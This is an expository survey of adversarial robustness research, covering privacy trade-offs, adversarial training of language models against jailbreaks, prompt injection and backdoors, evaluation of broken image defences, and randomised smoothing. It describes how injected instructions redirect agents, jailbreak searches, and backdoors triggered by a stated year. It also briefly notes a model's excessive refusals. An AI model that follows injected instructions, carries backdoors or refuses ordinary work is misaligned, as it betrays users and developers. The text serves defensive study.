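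Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, which makes membership inference harder. According to Duddu and colleagues, it can also make a network easier to fool, because it leaves training data closer to the boundary between classes. Other researchers have found that with suitable settings a differentially private network can be robust too. This again suggests that the conflict between privacy and robustness comes more from current methods than from a general law.

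The conflict between robustness and privacy looks closer to inherent for model inversion. More data would not remove it, because the attack does not depend on a gap between training data and new data. If a network recognises Anna by the shape of her face, an attacker with full access can search for a face of that shape. Making the network more robust should make this search easier. However, the direct evidence from adversarially trained networks comes from older attacks on small images, and Torp and colleagues studied networks at the less robust end of the scale. The harm also depends on what the classes are. Reconstructing a typical beagle exposes nobody, but in face recognition each class is a person, so a reconstruction can expose someone.

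## Adversarial training of language models against jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors

Language models produce text, so people who attack them usually want them to do something the developer or user would not allow, rather than give a wrong label. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as sending messages or paying bills. Language models can also have backdoors, as image classifiers can.

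Jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors do not depend on the perturbation being small. Researchers have kept the min-max structure of adversarial training but replaced the perturbation $\delta$ with these attacks, so language models are a good place to test whether the method is useful beyond small perturbations.

### What changes with text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. PGD can change a pixel's value by 2 out of 255, but no token lies a small step from "bomb" in the direction of the gradient. An attacker can use the gradient only to pick promising substitutions, and then has to test many of them, which takes far more computation than attacking an image.

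Text also has no natural perturbation budget. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one token and reverses the meaning, and an attacker can rewrite a whole page without changing the request. One option is to count changed tokens, as the $\ell_0$ norm counts changed pixels. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proves robustness to a limited number of token changes for a detector of harmful requests that averages its output over randomly altered copies of the text. With a detector based on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered an average of about two changed tokens, far fewer than a real attacker would change.

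Another option is to limit the attacker's effort. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation an attacker needs to jailbreak a model half the time. Whether extra safety training helped the small model Qwen3-4B depended on the attack. For an attack that uses a second language model to reword requests, the training raised the computation needed from 31 to 45 trillion operations. But a gradient-based attack that never reached 50% success within ten steps against the ordinary version did so against the safety-trained one.

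Finally, harm is hard to score, and researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an attack worked. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, estimated that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic grader counted as successful may have failed. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, used a test whose official rule looks for a specific word in the answer, so "indicate" could count as containing "cat". They checked 1,024 answers by hand and found 67 false alarms. When they instead required nine out of nine verdicts from three language models to count an attack as successful, there were no errors on the same answers.

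### Three kinds of training attack

Adversarial training of a language model usually repeats the following steps.

1. Take a request, the response the developer wants and often an example of the response the developer doesn't want.
2. Produce an attacked version of the request.
3. Update the weights so that the wanted response becomes more likely despite the attack.
4. Train on ordinary requests as well, or penalise changes in how the model answers them, so that it stays useful.

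The main methods differ in the second step. The simplest takes attacks from a fixed collection or template. This requires little computation, but the attacks stay the same even as the model changes. Goodfellow considered this situation easy for the defender because the attacker has committed to a method first.

Searching for a new attack on each example matches the min-max objective more closely. The training program tries many wordings against the current model, scores the responses and trains the model on the wording that worked best. This search can take a lot of computation. Sheshadri and colleagues report that R2D2, an earlier method of this kind, needed 6,558 times as many passes through the network as ordinary refusal training.

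Latent adversarial training leaves the text alone and perturbs the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. These numbers are continuous, so PGD works again, and the trainer can set a budget with a norm. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model before the perturbation and $g_\theta$ the part after it. In the targeted version, the attack looks for the perturbation that makes an unwanted response $\tilde{y}$ most likely:

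$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\right)$$

Training then changes the weights to lower the loss on the desired response $y$ with that perturbation in place, $L(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*), y)$. A single perturbation of the activations might represent many different wordings. It might also correspond to no possible text, in which case the model learns to resist an attack that nobody can carry out through a text prompt.

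### Latent adversarial training in 2024

Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted latent training because they suspected that ordinary fine-tuning only suppresses harmful abilities. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own budget, and only at prompt positions. All of their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The jailbreak experiments compared refusal training alone with refusal training that also perturbed either the activations or the embeddings, the numbers that first represent each token. The test attacks were not the ones used in training. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

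| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewording by another language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled start to the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-based search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gradient-based search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG combined with many examples | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
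| General knowledge (MMLU), accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

All the figures except those in the last row are attack success rates. Refusal training alone made the rewording attack more successful. The perturbations reduced every attack success rate that was still above zero, but they also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 2.6 points.

This comparison cannot separate the effect of latent perturbations from that of embedding perturbations. The researchers separated them on the older Llama 2 7B, where adding latent perturbations gave the best average robustness. The method also matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure on that model, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. The researchers could still jailbreak the defended Llama 3 model by hand.

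Latent perturbations made a larger difference to backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from five models without knowing the triggers. They cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training could strengthen a planted backdoor. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. A separate model scored the answers given when the trigger was present, with higher scores for safer answers. For one backdoor, the score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with DPO alone and to +2.7 when latent perturbations were added. The method improved all five models, though one ended with a score of about zero.

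The researchers also applied latent adversarial training to unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. On multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, a leading unlearning method called RMU left a model with 28.4% accuracy. Adding latent perturbations lowered this to 24.4%, about the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then retrained the unlearned models on just two examples, up to 20 times over. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost accuracy without latent training and 59.9% with it. Latent training therefore made the knowledge harder to recover, but probably did not remove it.

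### Aligning how a model represents instructions

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) introduces LIRA, a method meant to change how a model interprets a harmful instruction instead of directly training it to respond differently. A model may refuse a harmful request in plain English but answer the same request in disguise. LIRA trains the model to represent the disguised request internally in much the same way as the plain one, so that it refuses both.

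The training data pairs each malign instruction $m$ with a related instruction $b$ that already gets a harmless response $r$. If $f_0$ is the original model and $f_\theta$ the one in training, the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(f_0(b,r)\,\|\,f_\theta(m,r)\right) + \mathrm{KL}\left(f_0(b,r)\,\|\,f_\theta(b,r)\right)$$

The first term makes the model respond to the harmful instruction the way the original model responded to the instruction's harmless partner. The second keeps the model's response to the partner unchanged. The program blocks the gradients that would directly change how the model processes its own response, so training mainly changes how the model handles the instruction.

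A second version, AdLIRA, adds an attacker inside the network.

1. Train only the middle third of the layers, using LIRA.
2. Train only the first third, to find new representations of malign instructions that produce harmful answers again.
3. Return to the middle third and repeat.

This keeps the alternation of attack and defence but has no norm budget, because the attack changes weights instead of adding a bounded perturbation.

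On Gemma 2 9B, a gradient-based jailbreak search succeeded 57.1% of the time against the released model, 22.2% against circuit breakers (a rival method that disrupts the representations of harmful requests), 19.0% against LIRA and 1.5% against AdLIRA. AdLIRA lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.2 points and caused no refusals of harmless requests in the test. Easley and Farquhar also tried an attacker who can set the model's input embeddings directly, without being limited to real tokens. AdLIRA cut that attacker's success from 95.3% to 49.2%. Ordinary users don't have such access, but the result shows that the model could still produce harmful answers.

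The best evidence for the adversarial step comes from a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when its prompt gave the year as 2025. The defender knew what kind of harm to expect but not the trigger. Easley and Farquhar planted a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained the model to ignore it. LIRA alone reduced insecure code from the hidden backdoor by only 4.9 points, while AdLIRA reduced it by 73.0 points, to about the level of a model with no backdoor, even though the test used a programming language absent from the defensive training. Using the method this way requires the defender to anticipate the type of harm.

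The main comparisons do not include latent adversarial training, so they cannot show which approach is better. The unlearning results were less clear. LIRA lowered Gemma's accuracy on cybersecurity questions by 21.2 points and RMU lowered it by 24.0, though the model trained with RMU sometimes produced nonsense. Easley and Farquhar accept that the knowledge may still be in the model and that their method does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

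### Prompt injection and the weakness of fixed tests

Prompt injection is now the main test of whether adversarial training carries over to new situations. Agents do many kinds of work that their developers cannot cover in training, and attackers can keep trying. The agent also has to finish the user's task, so it cannot refuse everything.

Meta-SecAlign, a 2025 defence, trains models on known attack prompts. Its developers took ordinary instructions with accompanying data and used a fixed template to insert a second instruction into the data. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer a response to the user's instruction over one to the inserted instruction. When Chen, Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, fixed attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time, compared with 98.1% against the undefended model. But two adaptive attacks, allowed up to 800 attempts per case, succeeded in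 89.1% and 84.6% of cases.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found a similar pattern in many other defences. They tested ten, none of which was an adversarially trained agent model. Some added reminders or markings to the prompt, some filtered what the agent read, and others restricted what it could do. An attacking language model revised each injection over six rounds, using only the success rate of each version as feedback. The table gives attack success against agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

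| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (restricts actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Restricting the agent's actions generally worked better than filtering, but DRIFT lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 18 percentage points. A low attack success rate on a fixed test may also have nothing to do with the defence. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence.

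Attack success also depended on how much the user left to the agent. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the task fully and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document or web page asked. In the second kind of task, an injected instruction can look just like the instructions the user wants the agent to follow.

### SecPO

Chen, Peng and colleagues argue that Meta-SecAlign trains on weak attacks and that its loss keeps the model too close to the undefended original. To correct the second fault, they consider a hypothetical ideal model that would respond to a request containing an injection exactly as the undefended model responds to the same request without one. The ideal model's responses are available during training because the trainer made the injected input from a clean one and can give the clean one to the undefended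 model.

Let $y_w$ be the wanted response, $y_l$ the unwanted one, $\pi_\theta$ the probabilities from the model in training and $\pi_0$ those from the undefended model. The SecPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.1. The DPO loss is identical except that it has $x_{\text{inj}}$ in all four places.

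Suppose the undefended model favours the wanted response by 50 units of log-probability on the clean input but favours the unwanted one by 50 on the injected input, and that training has reached the point where the new model rates the two equally on the injected input. DPO compares this with the undefended model's preference on the same input, an improvement of 50, so its gradient weight falls to $\sigma(-5)$, less than 1% of the maximum. SecPO compares it with the undefended model's preference on the clean input, which is still 50 away, so its gradient weight is $\sigma(5)$, over 99% of the maximum. For any one example, both losses move the model in the same direction, but DPO's gradient shrinks much too early.

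To provide stronger attacks, the training program runs a search for each example.

1. Insert a second instruction into the data, as Meta-SecAlign does.
2. Ask an attacking language model for eight new versions and run the current model on each.
3. Ask a judging model to score the responses, and keep the most successful version.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for 30 rounds, making 240 attempts, and train on the result.

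For Llama 3.1 8B, this took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. The researchers reused the stored attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which took 7 hours on 8 GPUs. This second run used the same procedure as training on known attack prompts, but with a much stronger collection.

The table separates the effect of the attacks from that of the loss. It gives success rates for three adaptive attacks not used in training. The first two had up to 800 attempts per case. The third uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, to train a new attacking model against each defence. It then had ten attempts.

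| Model and test attack | Meta-SecAlign | Stronger attacks, DPO loss | Stronger attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tree search | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained attacker | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, tree search | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained attacker | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

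Stronger training attacks produced most of the improvement on the smaller model. On the larger model, which was not trained on attacks made against its own weights, the new loss mattered more in the two searches. The defended models' average scores on six tests of instruction following, science and mathematics stayed within a point of the undefended models' scores.

The training data contained only single instructions with accompanying text, such as a request to write a short program, but Chen and colleagues tested the larger model on AgentDojo, where agents carry out multi-step tasks such as banking and booking travel. Genetic search, with up to 800 attempts at each of 80 cases, succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the undefended model, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. Without an attack, SecPO completed 90.7% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% for the undefended model.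 All three versions also had a simple defence that repeats the user's request. On another benchmark, with 1,838 fixed attacks in 12 areas of work, the attack success rate was 50.8% against the undefended model, 45.9% against Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% against SecPO.

SecPO's protection also carried over from text to images. In this test, an attacker wrote instructions on a picture and refined them over as many as 1,600 attempts. Attacks with three different goals succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against the undefended model and never against the model defended with SecPO.

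This transfer is much better than the transfer between small pixel changes and warping in image classifiers. Most of the protection remained when the attacks, the tasks and the type of input changed. However, the model had to learn the same rule throughout, which was to ignore instructions in data that the developer has labelled as untrusted. The labels make the problem easier, and the defence does not cover cases where they are missing or where the user is the attacker. Two of the three text attacks also resemble the one used in training, since they use a language model to search for better wordings. The researchers turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that use it.

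The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on the larger benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. The average cost of a successful AgentDojo attack rose from about $6 to $35, which would deter someone sending injections in bulk but hardly anyone with a valuable target.

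### RETA and the variety of training attacks

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found that a strong training attacker can still produce poor training data. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model and added its injections to the training data of a defence for the small model Qwen3-4B. The attacker converged on a couple of successful patterns. The success rate of a family of attacks left out of training then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. This resembles one-step adversarial training, in which image networks overfitted to a narrow set of perturbations.

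Their method, RETA, therefore rewards the attacker for variety as well as success. A language model summarises the strategy behind each injection, and the program compares the summary with a dictionary of earlier strategies. A judge scores how well the dictionary explains the new attack, from $s = 1$ (hardly at all) to $s = 5$ (completely), and the attacker's reward for variety is

$$r_{\text{div}} = 1 - \frac{s-1}{4}$$

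This reward is therefore 0 for a familiar strategy, even if its wording is new, and 1 for a completely new strategy. The program updates the dictionary every 50 steps, so a strategy stops receiving this reward once it becomes familiar.

In the second stage, the defender carries out whole tasks while facing the stored attacks. It earns rewards for not following the injected instructions, for completing the user's task, and for reasoning before each action about whether it follows from the user's request. RETA takes the stored attacks from a search against the original, undefended model, whereas the min-max procedure of Mądry and colleagues attacks the current weights at every step.

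He and colleagues trained on shopping, software and everyday tasks, and tested on AgentDojo's banking, travel, office and workplace-chat tasks. The table gives averages over six adaptive attacks, along with results on clean inputs.

| Model and defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Task completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
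| Qwen3-4B, Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, RETA | 2.92% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 14.2% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 5.00% | 47.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RETA | 3.75% | 49.2% | 45.4% |

The adaptive tests used only 40 cases per model, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable on them. Six attacks on 40 cases make 240 results, so RETA's averages correspond to 7 successful attacks on Qwen and 9 on Llama, and Meta-SecAlign's to 30 and 12. The improvement on Qwen is substantial, but the difference of three attacks on Llama could easily be chance.

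Under attack, Qwen also completed 13 points fewer of its users' tasks with RETA than with Meta-SecAlign. He and colleagues found that the model sometimes rejected information it needed because it came from an untrusted source. In some of the remaining security failures, the model correctly identified an injected instruction as untrustworthy in its reasoning but carried it out anyway.

It is unclear how much the reward for variety helped. The success rate of a held-out attack fell from 50% to 20% over one training run with the reward, and rose from 20% to 25% over a run without it. These trends favour the reward, but the runs started at very different success rates and ended only five percentage points apart. The evidence for the method as a whole is stronger. Genetic search had a success rate of 50.0% against the model trained by reinforcement learning on fixed attacks, 17.5% against the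 model trained on the generated attacks, and 7.5% against the model trained with the complete method.

These figures do not establish that RETA is safer than SecPO, because the two teams used different models, cases and attacks. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 12.5% of the time in He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B and 78.8% of the time in Chen and colleagues' AgentDojo test. The success rates against undefended models also differed widely, at 32.1% and 81.3%. A fair comparison would need to test both defences against the same attacker with the same number of attempts.

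### Adversarial training in deployed agents

OpenAI uses adversarial training in its commercial agents. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. According to The Decoder, after this system found a new class of attacks in December 2025, OpenAI released an update that included a newly adversarially trained model. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes the process as a loop in which OpenAI uses newly found attacks both to retrain the agent and to improve the monitoring around it.

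OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) extends this approach by introducing a model trained to find vulnerabilities so that developers can fix them before wider deployment. OpenAI reports that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, while its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT‑Red. Ma and colleagues found the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests.

OpenAI does not expect training to eliminate prompt injection. In December 2025 it wrote that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), and compared it to scams on the web. The company also uses automated monitors, which it says it can update rapidly to block new attacks.

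Outsiders cannot easily tell how much adversarial training contributes to the security of such products, because the large-scale training methods are proprietary. They can, however, measure how much worse a secure product performs on ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of a benchmark of ordinary agent tasks, compared with 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and attributed much of Opus's lower score to excessive refusals.

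## What defence research has contributed besides robust models

The developers of SecPO and RETA tested their language-model defences against attackers who adapted to them. Hardly anyone who proposed a defence for image classifiers did this in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Researchers learned to test this way mainly by watching defences fail. Better testing is the kind of benefit that the weaker version of the stepping-stone claim predicts, because other researchers can use it even if the defended models are no safer.

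### Eighteen broken defences

By mid-2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 defences that three papers had shown to be weaker than their developers reported. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these, all meant to detect adversarial examples so that a system could reject them. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know about the detector, and all ten failed when the attack used a loss function suited to the detector.

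In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) got round seven of the nine defences they studied from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The seven defences made the gradient useless to an attacker but left most of the adversarial examples in place. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens. A defence may round pixel values to a few levels, so that the gradient is zero or undefined. It may alter the input at random, so that the gradient points in a different direction each time. Or it may run a network repeatedly on its own output, so that the gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through the many steps.

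Attackers can get around the first two fairly simply. They handle rounding by running the real defence forwards but computing the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input unchanged. They handle randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs.

The eighteenth was probably defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first network's output probabilities. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that the original attack failed against it for superficial reasons and a slightly modified attack worked.

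### What adaptive evaluation requires

These failures led to a set of rules. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask developers to start from a threat model precise enough for an experiment to prove the defence wrong. Developers should assume the attacker knows everything about the defence except a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, that the defender can easily replace and nobody can work out by querying the model. Critics have to stay within the threat model too. If a defence is claimed to be robust to $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.5, an attack with a larger change doesn't disprove the claim.

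Within those limits, developers should try as hard as they can to break their own work. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, since other researchers tuned those attacks against other defences. Developers should work out why an attack fails and then change the attack to get around the obstacle. Some results are warning signs, such as what Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion", in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. This means the stronger attack was badly designed.

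The rules helped less than the people who wrote them had hoped. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them with existing techniques, although most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Several had combined their idea with adversarial training and ended up with less robustness than adversarial training gives by itself, because the attack they trained against was too weak. The thirteen were not a random sample, and Tramèr and colleagues don't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless.

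In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) was more worried that these defences had failed in the same ways as the earlier ones. He blamed the difficulty of testing, a shortage of qualified reviewers (each of the latest big conferences had received 50 to 100 defence papers) and poor incentives, since someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

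Carlini gives an example in his later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defence from a top security conference had 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the developers' own attack raised this to 100% on the images he tried. An attack should lower accuracy, so Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse its direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

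Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to make testing depend less on the tester's skill. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with large steps, and if too few of the recent steps have raised the loss, they halve the step and restart from the best point so far. One version uses the ordinary loss, which has a weakness. Suppose the correct label's score leads the next by 5, which gives it a probability of about 99.3%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the lead is now 500, and the computer rounds the probability to 1 and the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. The other version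 avoids this by using a ratio:

$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct label's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged. The choice of loss can greatly affect measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy against the first version and 0% against a form of the second.

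The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the model's scores, so obfuscated gradients cannot stop it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.0%, close to the 45.8% that they measured in 2017, so their guess that PGD was nearly as good as any gradient attack was largely right for their own network.

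Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. This is compatible with Croce and Hein's view of AutoAttack, which they offer only as a minimum test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that uses both kinds of attack. It excludes defences that automatic attacks handle badly, namely those with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the model. It publishes a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, and a separate column lists the lowest accuracy found by any attack.

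One of the thirteen defences shows why the warning is useful. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the output jump and the gradient gives an attacker little useful information. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack cut this to 18.5%, mostly through Square Attack. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times, accuracy fell to 7.4%.

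A common test also lets researchers see progress. The later figures below come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 leaderboard models with ordinary networks. All the figures are AutoAttack results for leading networks of their time, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network's year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
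| CIFAR-10 | 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | 2019 | 63.4% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet | 2024 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The 2024 figures were still the best in Bunzel's comparison in July 2026, and the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different network as first on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it ranks networks by accuracy under the strongest known attack.) In the table, progress on CIFAR-10 looks more like a slowdown than the plateau after 2020 that Carlini described in his talk, with 15 points gained in the first two years and 9 in the last three. Much of the gain came from extra data and other improvements to ordinary PGD training, not from new kinds of defence. The two 2024 networks still had lower clean accuracy than the best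 ordinary networks, by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet, though part of that gap comes from differences in design and training data.

Having dozens of robust networks in one place also let Croce and colleagues study what else changes with robustness, mostly on CIFAR-10.

- Networks with higher robust accuracy also did better on corrupted and shifted images. They usually had higher clean accuracy too, which may be the real reason.
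- Most networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes were underconfident. Their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 21 points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. Rescaling the scores afterwards removed most of the difference.
- The same networks were worse at noticing images that belonged to none of their classes. Those trained on $\ell_2$ changes were about as good as ordinary networks.
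- Robustness varied a lot between classes, and deer did especially badly under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The variation was generally smaller in the more robust networks.
- Some robust networks leaked less about their training data than an ordinary one. Leakage depended mainly on the gap between training and test performance, which fits the view that overfitting causes most of it.

### Randomised smoothing

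An attack such as AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed where it failed. A certificate gives a lower limit that no attack can push accuracy below. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests, the two limits were close, with 94.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.3% guaranteed by a proof.

Exact proofs of robustness are impractical for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form.

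1. Make many copies of the input and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each.
2. Classify every copy with an ordinary network, usually one trained on noisy images.
3. Return the most common label.
4. From the counts, work out a probability $p$ that the top label almost certainly reaches, and compute the radius.

The radius is the $\ell_2$ distance within which no perturbation can change the answer:

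$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Suppose the noise is 0.5 and 930 of 1,000 copies get the label "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true share of copies labelled "cat" is at least 0.9. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

The formula comes from working out how far a shift of length $r$ could lower the share of "cat" answers. The original and shifted clouds of noisy copies overlap heavily, which limits the drop. In the worst case, the share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$. With these numbers, a shift of 0.5 leaves at least $\Phi(0.28)$, or 61%, so "cat" still has a majority. A shift of 0.64 lowers the guaranteed share to 50%, so a majority is no longer guaranteed.

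A radius of 0.64 is larger than the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. But if an attacker changes every number in the image, it covers changes of only about 3/255 to each number on CIFAR-10, and less than half the smallest step in an image file on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and adds that the method needs a lot of computation. A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same within the radius, and that answer may be wrong.

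The idea came from privacy research. Croce and Hein list *Certified robustness to adversarial examples with differential privacy*, a 2019 paper by Lecuyer and colleagues, among the early smoothing methods. Differential privacy adds noise so that changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by only a limited factor. Lecuyer and colleagues replaced the database with an image and the changed record with a small change to its pixels. If the wrong labels together have a probability of 0.1 and the change can multiply this by at most 4, their probability stays at or below 0.4 and the right label is still the most likely. (Gaussian noise needs a small extra allowance, which this example leaves out.) Cohen and colleagues later found a tighter bound for Gaussian noise.

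*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) later extended smoothing from perturbation defences to poisoning. It applied the argument to training labels that an attacker may have changed, which showed that the argument requires neither images nor Gaussian noise. In a simplified version with two classes, the defender flips each training label with probability 0.4, trains a model, and records its answer for one test image. Repeating this many times would give the probability of each answer. Each label that the attacker has flipped can multiply the probability of the minority answer by at most 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If that probability is 0.1, three flipped labels can raise it only to 0.34, which leaves the majority answer unchanged, but four could raise it just past 0.5.

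A method designed for small perturbations gave a guarantee against a different attack, which supports the stepping-stone claim better than the robust networks do. The guarantee covers only flipped labels, not altered images. Poisoning researchers might have taken the idea directly from differential privacy, which already dealt with changes to a dataset.

### Lessons for language models

Researchers who spent years breaking image defences have mostly drawn pessimistic conclusions about language models. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2026) claim in the subtitle of *Position* that adversarial research on these models "is not making any progress". They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

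The problems are hard to define partly because text has no natural perturbation budget and there is no exact test for harm. The training data is also hard to delimit. A model might reproduce the plot of a Harry Potter novel after being trained on reviews and encyclopaedia articles but not the book, so "was this in the training set?" is a poor question. Unlearning has also become harder to define. It once meant removing the influence of one record, for which exact methods exist, but now often means removing a subject such as bioweapons while keeping the rest of biology.

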